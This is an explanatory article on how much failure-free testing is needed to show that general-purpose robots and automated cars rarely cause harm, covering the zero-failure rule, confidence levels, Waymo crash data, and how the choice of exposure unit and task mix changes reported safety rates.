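# How much evidence shows that a general-purpose robot rarely causes harm

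## What a claim about rare failures says

A general-purpose robot is meant to carry out many tasks in many places, including tasks that nobody listed in advance. Most robots at work today are of an older kind. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million, mostly machines that repeat a single job such as spraying cars. A general-purpose robot runs on a robot policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. Such a robot can injure people or damage property, and anyone who builds, buys, insures or regulates it needs to know how often it does. Serious harm may come only once in many thousands of uses, so a trial of ordinary length will usually end before any occurs.

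Some of these robots already work in homes. In July 2026, Tau Robotics began offering San Francisco residents a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. The robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash (CBS News, *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, 2026). Suppose a similar, hypothetical robot has done 300 household tasks without hurting anyone.

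That record rules out a high injury rate. A robot that injured someone in one task out of ten would have almost no chance of completing 300 tasks without an injury. But a robot that injures someone once in 1,000 tasks would complete 300 without an injury about three times out of four, so this record isn't enough to distinguish it from a robot that never injures anyone.

### Failures of what kind, and per what

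A task failure occurs when a robot does not do what someone asked. A harmful failure injures someone or damages something, and assessors grade it by severity, from a chipped plate to a death. Either can happen without the other. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, describe a robot that tries to wash a cup but closes its gripper without securing it. If the cup stays where it was, the robot has failed at the task but caused no harm. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The robot has delivered the snack, but the child may choke on it, so a robot with a high success rate can still cause harm often. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends that developers log "unsafe successes" like this one, along with near misses and catastrophic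 failures.

Some harm also happens after the robot has finished a task. Another example in Sinha and colleagues is a blanket left on a space heater, which may not catch fire until much later. An observer who assesses each task as the robot leaves the room would record that one as harmless. The 300 tasks are therefore useful evidence only if someone checked for harm afterwards.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of exposure. The exposure measure is the unit for counting use, such as miles, robot-hours, tasks or contacts with people. The choice of unit greatly affects how a number sounds. As Rachman and colleagues point out, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. If each task takes 50 movements, that is also one mistake in every two tasks. Most of these mistakes may be harmless, so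 the claim must also state the kind of failure. For the household robot, the unit will be the task and the failure will be an injury to a person.

A failure rate also applies only to a particular operating profile, which is how often each kind of task, object, place and person occurs in actual use. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, called it the operational profile and told software testers to pick test cases in the same proportions. Suppose a robot injures someone once in a million cleaning tasks but once in 50 cooking tasks. If cooking makes up 5% of what its owners ask for, the overall rate is about 1 in 1,000 tasks. A trial that included only cleaning would almost certainly miss the problem, even after tens of thousands of tasks.

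"The robot is 99% safe" is too vague to check. A checkable claim would be that this robot, running this version of its policy, in homes of this sort and on this mix of tasks, injures someone in at most 1 task in 100. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* would have the claim specify the gripper, sensors, workspace and categories of object too. The claim also needs a calculation of how strongly the evidence supports it.

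### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability that a task ends in a harmful failure. The probability that one task goes cleanly is 1 − p. If p is the same for every task, and the outcome of one task has no bearing on the next, the probability of n clean tasks in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If a robot's probability of failure per trial, p, is 1 in 100, its chance of completing n = 300 trials without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

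The rule runs this calculation backwards. Choose a confidence level C, say 95%. Then find the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 1 − C, here 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. Similarly, n trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most 3/n.

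Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of keyhole operations, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to automated cars and calculated a requirement of 275 million miles without a death.

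For the household robot, 3/300 is 1 in 100, so 300 tasks without an injury support only the claim that the injury rate is at most one per 100 tasks, at 95% confidence. A household that gave the robot three chores a day could see an injury about every five weeks without contradicting that claim. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tasks are too few to show it.

Tighter targets raise the number of tasks in proportion.

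| Target rate of harmful failure | Chance of 300 clean tasks at exactly that rate | Clean tasks needed (95% confidence) | Tasks needed if one of them fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 300 | 474 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 3,000,000 | 4,740,000 |

In a pilot the size of Tau's, if a robot did three chores in one visit to each of 1,000 households and nobody came to harm, the 3,000 tasks would support a harm rate of at most 1 in 1,000 per task. Ten harm-free visits to each household would support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Supporting 1 in a million would require 1,000 harm-free visits to each household, or 19 years of weekly visits.

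The last column allows for a single harmful failure during the trial. The probability of seeing no more than one failure in n tasks is

(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1)

where the first term covers a clean run and the second covers the n places at which one failure could fall. Writing m for n·p, the expression is close to e^(−m)·(1 + m) when p is small, and it drops to 5% when m reaches 4.74. One failure thus raises the requirement from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, an increase of more than half. If the household robot had hurt someone in one of its 300 tasks, the supportable claim would weaken from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 63. It would take some 174 further clean tasks to get back.

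Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, apply the same calculation to a real case, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings show that it should. The target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands (occasions when the software must act), at 99% confidence. Showing this takes 4,603 demands without a failure, or 6,636 if one fails.

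### What 95% confidence means

A bound on a failure rate is incomplete without its confidence level, because the same record supports quite different bounds depending on the level chosen. At 99% confidence, 300 tasks without a failure support a rate of at most 1 in 65. At 50% confidence, they support a rate of at most 1 in 430. Kalra and Paddock report that the car industry sometimes uses the 50% level for components.

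In the claim "at most 1 in 100, with 95% confidence", the 95% describes how the method performs over many trials. Whatever a robot's true rate, the method will produce a bound below that rate in no more than 5% of trials. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the robot's rate is below 1 in 100. Once a particular trial is over, the bound either covers the true rate or it does not, which is why Kalra and Paddock refer to a confidence level rather than a probability.

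An example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that 1,000 robot designs each go through a 300-task trial. Of these, 950 injure someone in just over 1 in 100 tasks, and the other 50 in 1 in 10,000. About 46 of the poor designs will finish without injuring anyone by luck, as will about 49 of the good ones. The makers of all 95 can now claim a rate of at most 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and nearly half of them will be wrong. This is consistent with the 95% confidence level, which limits the share of poor designs that pass to about 5% but doesn't limit how many of the passing designs are poor. If 500 of the designs were poor and 500 good, only about one claim in 20 would be wrong, even though each claim would rest on the same test result.

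To get a probability that this robot is safe, an assessor therefore has to bring in a belief about it from before the trial. Littlewood and Wright try the belief that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the number of clean demands required falls only from 4,603 to 4,602. This near-agreement probably helps the misreading persist. But it depends on a rather odd belief, since anyone who held it before the test would give the reactor software only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting its target.

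### Three assumptions

The zero-failure rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, that they are independent of each other, and that the robot does not change while they run. The reactor software came close to meeting all three assumptions, which is harder for a general-purpose robot. The parties agreed that the utility's simulator produced demands statistically representative of those in real operation. Littlewood and Wright thought independence was reasonable because real demands come far apart in time and the system probably keeps no memory of the last one. Engineers could also leave the software unchanged until the test ended.

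Drawing a representative sample of real use requires an operating profile, which describes how often each task and setting will occur. Nobody has one in advance for a robot that accepts any spoken request. Testers can only try the tasks they think of, in the homes they can get into. The doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) holds that reliability in use "differs fundamentally" from strong performance in controlled evaluation. Even a very long record without failures may therefore come from tasks that don't represent real use.

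Household tasks are not fully independent, because one task can affect a later one (a lid left loose after breakfast can cause a spill at lunch) and because 300 tasks in one kitchen partly repeat each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic" when no failures have been seen.

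The remaining assumption is that the robot does not change. Musa and Ackerman reserve the constant failure rate for unchanging software under an unchanging profile, such as the firmware in a computer terminal. Robot policies change. Gao and colleagues describe a system that pools the experience of sixteen two-armed robots, trains an improved policy on it and then runs that policy on the robots. They add that robots in one fleet may be running different versions at the same moment. A count of clean tasks across such a fleet combines the records of several different programs.

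After a harmful failure, the developer will fix the fault and could then be required to discard the old record and complete 300 new tasks without harm. Littlewood and Wright show that this is not always the cautious choice, because it also discards the evidence of the failure. Suppose the fixes do nothing and the robot still injures someone once in 100 tasks on average. It has a 4.9% chance of passing any one 300-task trial, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

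A constant rate might still be justified. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of automated vehicles, suggests that separate safety subsystems without machine learning might keep the overall failure rate low and steady even as the learned parts change. In a household robot, this would be a safety function, a simpler part of the machine that limits speed or force whatever the policy commands. The study acknowledges a weakness in this argument, which is that changing the learned part also changes the mix of failures that the safety subsystem can and cannot catch. For example, a force limit will soften a collision under any version of the policy, but it won't stop the robot from leaving a blanket on a heater.

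## The calculation for automated cars

The zero-failure rule is best known for its use with automated cars, but the argument began with aircraft. Safety rules for airliners allow critical equipment less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this figure reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems. The figure did not cover software faults, because the bodies that wrote the certification guidelines had concluded that no available method could measure them well enough.

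*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long a direct test would take. A flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 computers running side by side, the wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

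Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones are rarer and rarer. Butler and Finelli tried this method on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

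Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without incident, there is an even chance of 1,000 more, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of a million more. An observer must see a billion such hours before there is an even chance of another billion. Anyone who claims more than this is relying on beliefs that did not come from the test.

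Butler and Finelli called the result "a terrible bind", since engineers had to either relax the requirement or give up on measuring it. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design systems whose safety doesn't depend on software being that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Readers later took figures like this for a universal limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never proposed one, and that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

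### Three questions about miles

In a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organization, Kalra and Paddock examined the same problem for automated cars, using human drivers' safety record as the benchmark. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the rate that the aviation rule allows. Even this rate was far too low for test fleets to verify. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves, a distance over which average human drivers would cause about 0.014 deaths.

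Kalra and Paddock first asked how far automated cars must drive without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. By the zero-failure rule, the answer is 275 million miles at 95% confidence. Their example fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years to reach that distance.

No real fleet will avoid deaths forever, so the second question was how far the cars must drive to estimate their death rate to a given precision. If a fleet records x deaths, chance alone makes that count vary by about √x. A 95% interval extends 1.96·√x on either side of x, which as a fraction of x is 1.96/√x. If δ is the precision wanted and λ is the car's death rate per mile, the required deaths and miles are

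x = (1.96 / δ)²  and  n = x / λ

For a precision of 20%, x is 96. If the cars are about as safe as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred, which would take the same fleet 400 years. A precision of 10% would quadruple both the deaths and the miles needed.

The third question was how far the cars must drive to show that they are better than people. Let H be the human death rate. The test succeeds if the upper end of the car's confidence interval falls below H:

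(x + 1.645·√x) / n < H

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only the upper end matters here. Replacing x with λn, the number of deaths to expect, and solving for n gives

n = λ · (1.645 / (H − λ))²

For a car that is truly 20% safer, λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43.

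A car that really is 20% safer would still fail a trial of 5 billion miles about half the time by chance, because its expected result lies exactly on the pass mark. The trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, is therefore 50%. To raise the power to 80%, Kalra and Paddock add 0.842 to the 1.645, which increases the distance to about 11 billion miles.

American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so each test distance is about 70 times shorter for injuries than for deaths.

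| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Time for 100 cars | Miles, for injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 12.5 years | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 125 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 50% power | 5 billion | 225 years | 70 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 500 years | 161 million |

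### Why a small improvement costs so much

The cost rises steeply as the car's rate approaches the human rate. If A is the improvement, so that λ = (1 − A)·H, the formula for 80% power becomes

n = (1 − A) / A² · 2.487² / H

The required mileage rises steeply as the improvement shrinks, because the formula divides by A². Showing a 10% improvement takes about 51 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Doubling the miles doubles the gap between the human and the automated death counts, but the random variation in those counts also grows, by a factor of √2. The fleet therefore has to drive about four times as far to detect an improvement half as large.

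A large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate, though the formula exaggerates the difference. For a car that is 80% safer, it gives about 180 million miles, which is too low, because even a car that never kills anyone needs 275 million. The formula assumes that death counts follow a bell curve, an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend for more than 30 expected failures. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives about 580 million miles. Human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average over that distance, and the cars would pass if they caused two or fewer.

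The figure of 6.3 also applies to other harms. If a machine causes 80% less of some harm than people do, a test with 80% power needs as much exposure as it takes people to cause that harm about 6.3 times.

Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as a known constant, but warned that it is not one. Police never hear of many crashes, and one correction for this would raise the injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles and double the crash rate. The death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.34 by 2022. At the 2022 rate, answering the first question would take 224 million miles instead of 275 million. When the human rate is uncertain, the test has to allow for error in both that rate and the cars' rate, which takes more miles.

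A regulator could also set a weaker requirement, a non-inferiority test, in which the cars only have to be shown to be no more than an agreed margin worse than human drivers. Suppose the margin is 10% and the cars are actually 20% safer. The gap to detect is then 30% of the human rate instead of 20%, and the required distance falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion. That is still more than a test fleet could drive before release. Kalra and Paddock mention this option but don't work it through.

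They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would also need simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* later reworked their figures to include evidence from before the driving. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) still cite the billions of miles as a reason to test cars in simulated traffic that is more dangerous than real traffic.

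### What a large fleet has since shown

Waymo's automated taxis have now driven far enough to answer some of these questions. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions.

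| Crashes involving | Human rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers over 271.3 million miles | Waymo's count | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. For the most severe category, three crashes in 271.3 million miles mean a rate of at most 0.029 per million miles at 95% confidence, about a seventh of the human rate. Statistical evidence on milder injuries came much earlier. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. This fits the RAND arithmetic, because injuries are common and the improvement was about four times the 20% in the table.

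Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required in the first question, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. The fleet was covering more than 4 million miles a week when Waymo published an earlier update. At 4 million a week, it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, enough to show an 80% reduction in deaths if there is one. Showing a 20% reduction at that pace would take until the late 2070s.

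Some narrower comparisons are unsettled too. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected from human drivers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The data also exclude freeways, where the cars have driven too little for a comparison.

Taxis between passengers have nobody inside to injure, which probably explains some of the fall in injuries but not most of it. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether the taxi is empty, fell by the same 82%. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, who may raise its injury rate. Waymo cites insurance data from 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models. This comparison accounts for old cars but not for drunk drivers, for whom nobody has good mileage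 figures.

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in four cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, gives the details. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and the reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. It also said the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

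### Evidence from deployment, across many versions

Waymo's cars drove nearly all of these miles after release, with paying passengers, so the record doesn't contradict RAND's argument that nobody could drive enough miles beforehand. Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from tests and analysis, to decide what to release. It uses the crash record as a later check on that process.

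The record also pools many releases of software and hardware. Waymo argues that smaller groups of miles have less statistical power and that recent miles dominate the total. Researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of automatic braking in the same way. Pooling is reasonable for judging the effect of the service so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the current version, which may be better or worse than the average of its predecessors.

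The time needed to evaluate a single software version on its own data depends on the severity of the harm. Suppose one version causes 80% less harm than human drivers, and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. By the 6.3 rule, showing the reduction in injury crashes would take 1.7 million miles, or about three days of driving. Showing it for serious injuries would take 30 million miles, or seven to eight weeks, and for deaths nearly three years. If engineers replace the software every few weeks, only the comparison for milder injuries is likely to finish before the version is replaced.

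Comparing a version with the one before it is harder still, because the older version already crashes so rarely. If the older version has Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, showing that a new version is 20% better, with 80% power, would take about 185 million miles, or 11 months of driving by the whole fleet. Kalra and Paddock predicted that verifying a change would take more driving as the cars improved. Whether an old version's record can count towards a new one therefore matters for any robot whose policy changes often.

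### What made the calculation possible

Everyone in this debate measures exposure in miles. Odometers record them, and public agencies estimate the total for human drivers, so Kalra and Paddock could take their benchmark from published tables. Comparisons can still go wrong if one rate is based on crashes and the other on crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 75% worse if its rate were compared with the 1.9 figure instead.

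The human statistics are also detailed enough to match the places where the cars drive. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's Phoenix area and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore weights the human rates by how much its cars drive in each part of a city. Because people drive billions of miles in those cities, random error in the human counts hardly affects the result. The number of unreported human crashes remains uncertain, and Waymo has to use a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

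Driving is also a narrow task. A car has to move people along roads without hitting anything, and most of the harm it can do comes from collisions, which leave a police report, a deployed airbag or an insurance claim. The rates of a few categories of crash therefore measure most of what people mean by a car's safety.

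## Choosing a unit of exposure when tasks are open-ended

Household robots have no unit of exposure that works as well as miles do for cars. A robot may spend one hour folding laundry in an empty room and the next carrying hot soup past a toddler, yet both hours count equally when exposure is measured in hours. Other units also fail to capture some differences in risk, and the choice of unit can change which of two robots looks safer.

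Robot makers often publish several counts for one deployment. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment at a car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a humanoid robot loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. If we assume the robot injured nobody, the zero-failure rule gives a separate bound for each count.

| Unit | Figure's count | Injury rate that a clean record would support (95% confidence) |
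|---|---|---|
| Hours of running | 1,250 | 1 in 420 hours |
| Parts loaded | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 parts |
| Cars | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 cars |
| Steps | 1.2 million | 1 in 400,000 steps |
| Miles walked | 200 | 1 in 67 miles |

All five bounds rest on the same evidence, though "1 in 400,000 steps" sounds much more reassuring than "1 in 420 hours". Anyone can convert between the units while the robot does one job at one pace, because it handles an average of 72 parts an hour. The conversion fails when the job changes. BMW Group, for example, is moving to a newer model, Figure 03, which will sequence parts in logistics, where a count of sheet-metal parts means little.

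### Hours, with and without people nearby

Robot-hours are easy to record for any robot, but they include idle time, so a maker could lower its injury rate per hour by leaving robots switched on overnight. Figure required its robot to load three parts every 84 seconds, so 90,000 parts should have taken about 700 hours. The robot ran for more than 1,250 hours, presumably because of waiting, pauses and slower cycles. Loading was limited to 37 seconds per cycle, or about 310 hours in all. If all the danger came from loading, the injury rate per hour of loading would be about four times the rate per hour of running.

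Aviation has a similar difficulty, because much of the danger in a flight comes at take-off and landing. If all of it came then, a ten-hour flight would look ten times safer per hour than a one-hour flight, although passengers on both would face the same risk. That is a reason to count flights as well as hours. For a household robot, the most dangerous moments might be picking up a knife or handing over a hot drink.

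Counting only powered hours with a person within reach removes most of the idle time. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that standards for safety functions already consider something similar, the time a person spends near the hazard, along with how severe the injury could be and whether the person could avoid it. But most of these standards come from industry and assume healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace. Under this unit, an hour beside a toddler would count the same as an hour beside a technician. The unit also misses harm that happens after everyone has left the room, and a robot that fails to notice a person won't log the hour.

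The result also depends on assumptions about where people stand. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) estimates dangerous failures per hour for a system that predicts where a person will move, so that the robot can keep clear. Danger requires both a wrong prediction and a robot in the way:

P(dangerous failure) = P(wrong prediction) × P(contact, given a wrong prediction)

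The study estimates the second factor by replaying each wrong prediction with an imaginary person at random positions around the robot. Placing that person farther away would lower the hourly figure without improving the system.

### Tasks, objects and contacts

Warehouse operators and their suppliers tend to count objects. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports on a humanoid that carries storage containers at a site run by the logistics company GXO. Siemens judged another humanoid by whether it could move 60 containers an hour, run for more than eight hours and succeed in over 90% of its attempts. Surgeons count operations, which suits patients because a patient usually faces one operation at a time.

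Units like these measure the work a customer wants, but they hide differences in difficulty and danger. Carrying an empty container down an aisle and handing scissors to a child each count as one object handling. A task can also be almost any length. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) ran robot policies in simulation and counted breaches of safety rules, such as dropping an object or touching a clean bowl after handling raw food. In simulated kitchens, the share of runs with at least one breach rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest. A maker could therefore improve its rate per task by splitting long jobs into short ones or filling the log with easy requests.

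A robot can also look safer per attempt because it achieves less. When Huang and colleagues gave one policy a long list of safety instructions, the share of unsafe runs fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but the success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. The instructions look mildly helpful per attempt, but the number of unsafe runs per completed task rose from 1.6 to 9.4.

Contacts with people are a natural unit for a robot that feeds patients or helps them out of bed. However, counting contacts leaves out fires, spills and falling objects. It also includes contacts the robot makes by mistake, so a robot that often bumps into people can have a lower injury rate per contact, because most of the bumps are harmless. A maker could also lower the rate by adding thousands of harmless handovers.

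### A ranking that flips

Suppose robot A does 60 tasks an hour and harms someone once per million tasks. Robot B does 5 tasks an hour and harms someone once per 200,000. The hourly rate is the rate per task multiplied by the number of tasks per hour.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Safer robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | 60 | 5 | |
| Harm per task | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | A, by a factor of 5 |
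| Harm per working hour | 1 in 16,700 | 1 in 40,000 | B, by a factor of 2.4 |

The right comparison depends on whether the number of tasks or the number of working hours stays fixed. A home that needs 20 chores a day will need them whichever robot it buys, so it should prefer A, which would harm someone about once in 137 years, compared with once in 27 years for B. Someone who works an eight-hour shift beside a robot that never runs out of work is safer next to B. If the home leaves its robot on all day and counts every powered hour, A again ranks as safer, with one harm in 1.2 million hours compared with one in 240,000 for B, because A spends nearly all of its day idle.

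Real robots also differ in speed by large factors. IIoT World, a trade publication, reports that a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot handles 310 units an hour on an electronics line, about five times the pace of the Siemens trial. *Habilis-β* (2026) compares two versions of one policy whose ranking reverses with the unit of exposure, though it counts interventions instead of injuries. In simulated one-hour runs, the slower version completed about 250 tasks an hour and went 72.4 seconds between interventions, while the faster version completed about 573 and went 39.2 seconds. The faster version therefore needed about 1.8 times as many interventions per hour, but about a fifth fewer per completed task.

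### Interventions and demands

An intervention is a moment when a person has to pause, reset or rescue the robot. Figure set a goal of none per shift. Interventions are a sign of failure rather than a measure of exposure, but developers often report the time between them as if it were a safety record. In the *Habilis-β* simulations, an intervention meant that the robot had not finished a task within 15 or 30 seconds, depending on the task. Longer time limits would have produced fewer interventions from the same robot. The real-world *Habilis-β* tests also counted emergency stops, so one total covers both slow and dangerous work.

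Robots can also stop themselves and ask for help, and *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* defines an intervention rate as the share of time they spend doing so. According to the paper, this rate is very sensitive to how developers calibrate the warning system and set its threshold. A low rate may mean that the robot is competent or that it often fails to detect problems. Watchful staff can also prevent harm, so a record without harm under supervision is weak evidence about how the robot would behave on its own.

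Demands, the occasions when a safety function has to act, were easy to count for the reactor software. For software that makes decisions continually, assessors have to define what counts as a demand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) counts each decision by a car's safety monitor to allow or override a planned movement. Counting every camera image would multiply the exposure without adding any evidence.

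In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one narrow set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. It therefore missed one danger per 25,000 decisions. But if only 100 of those decisions involved real danger, it missed one danger in 50. Nobody could work out either rate from a log that recorded only "four failures", and Salako and Muhammad find that assessors using records without such detail can reach "dangerously optimistic" conclusions even when they try to be cautious. It can also be hard to tell whether a danger was real. If a car brakes and no collision follows, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

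Huang and colleagues count an event each time a safety rule applies, for example when the robot grasps or releases an object. Policies that failed more often triggered more events, through retries and accidental contacts. A policy with 20 breaches in 400 events has a lower breach rate than one with 10 breaches in 100, although it committed twice as many breaches. A robot that freezes early in a task also appears safe, because it triggers few events.

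Counting breaches per event can also show when a drop in breaches doesn't mean a policy has become safer. In one experiment, extra training raised a policy's success rate from 17.8% to 54.7% and reduced breaches by 26%. Events also fell by 26%, so the policy was no safer each time a rule applied.

Safety engineers usually convert failures per demand into failures per hour. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) rates a humanoid's stopping system in dangerous failures per hour, even though wear on the switches that cut its power depends on how many times they operate. The conversion requires an assumption about how often the robot will stop. If a switch fails dangerously once in a million operations, it will average one dangerous failure per million hours at one stop an hour, but one per 17,000 hours or so at one stop a minute. A robot in a crowded kitchen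 may stop far more often than its designers assumed.

### The mix of tasks

Whichever unit an assessor chooses, the overall rate depends on the operating profile. If wᵢ is the share of use in task class i and λᵢ is the failure rate in that class, the overall rate is

λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ

The example is a household robot that mostly tidies, sometimes cooks and occasionally helps its elderly owner out of a chair. The last two columns show the expected harms per million tasks, first for this mix of tasks and then for a mix in which the owner asks for help with the chair more often.

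| Task class | Share of use | Harm rate per task | Harms per million tasks | Harms after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | 90%, then 86% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cooking | 9% | 1 in 50,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Helping someone up | 1%, then 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| All tasks | 100% | | 7.7 | 27.7 |

Helping the owner up accounts for 1% of tasks and about two-thirds of the harm. If its share rises to 5%, the overall rate of harm increases by a factor of 3.6, with no change to the robot or its software. A car's failure rate can change with the weather in the same way. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that meets adverse conditions in 14% of situations in winter and 9% in summer. If all its failures happened in adverse conditions, its failure rate would be 36% lower in summer. In the paper's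 example, even with 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones.

A pooled record can provide very little evidence about a rare class of tasks. Suppose the household robot completes 300,000 tasks without harm, of which 3,000 involve helping someone up. The zero-failure rule supports a harm rate of at most 1 in 100,000 overall, but only 1 in 1,000 for helping someone up. In general, the bound for a class that makes up a share wᵢ of the tasks is weaker than the pooled bound by a factor of 1/wᵢ.

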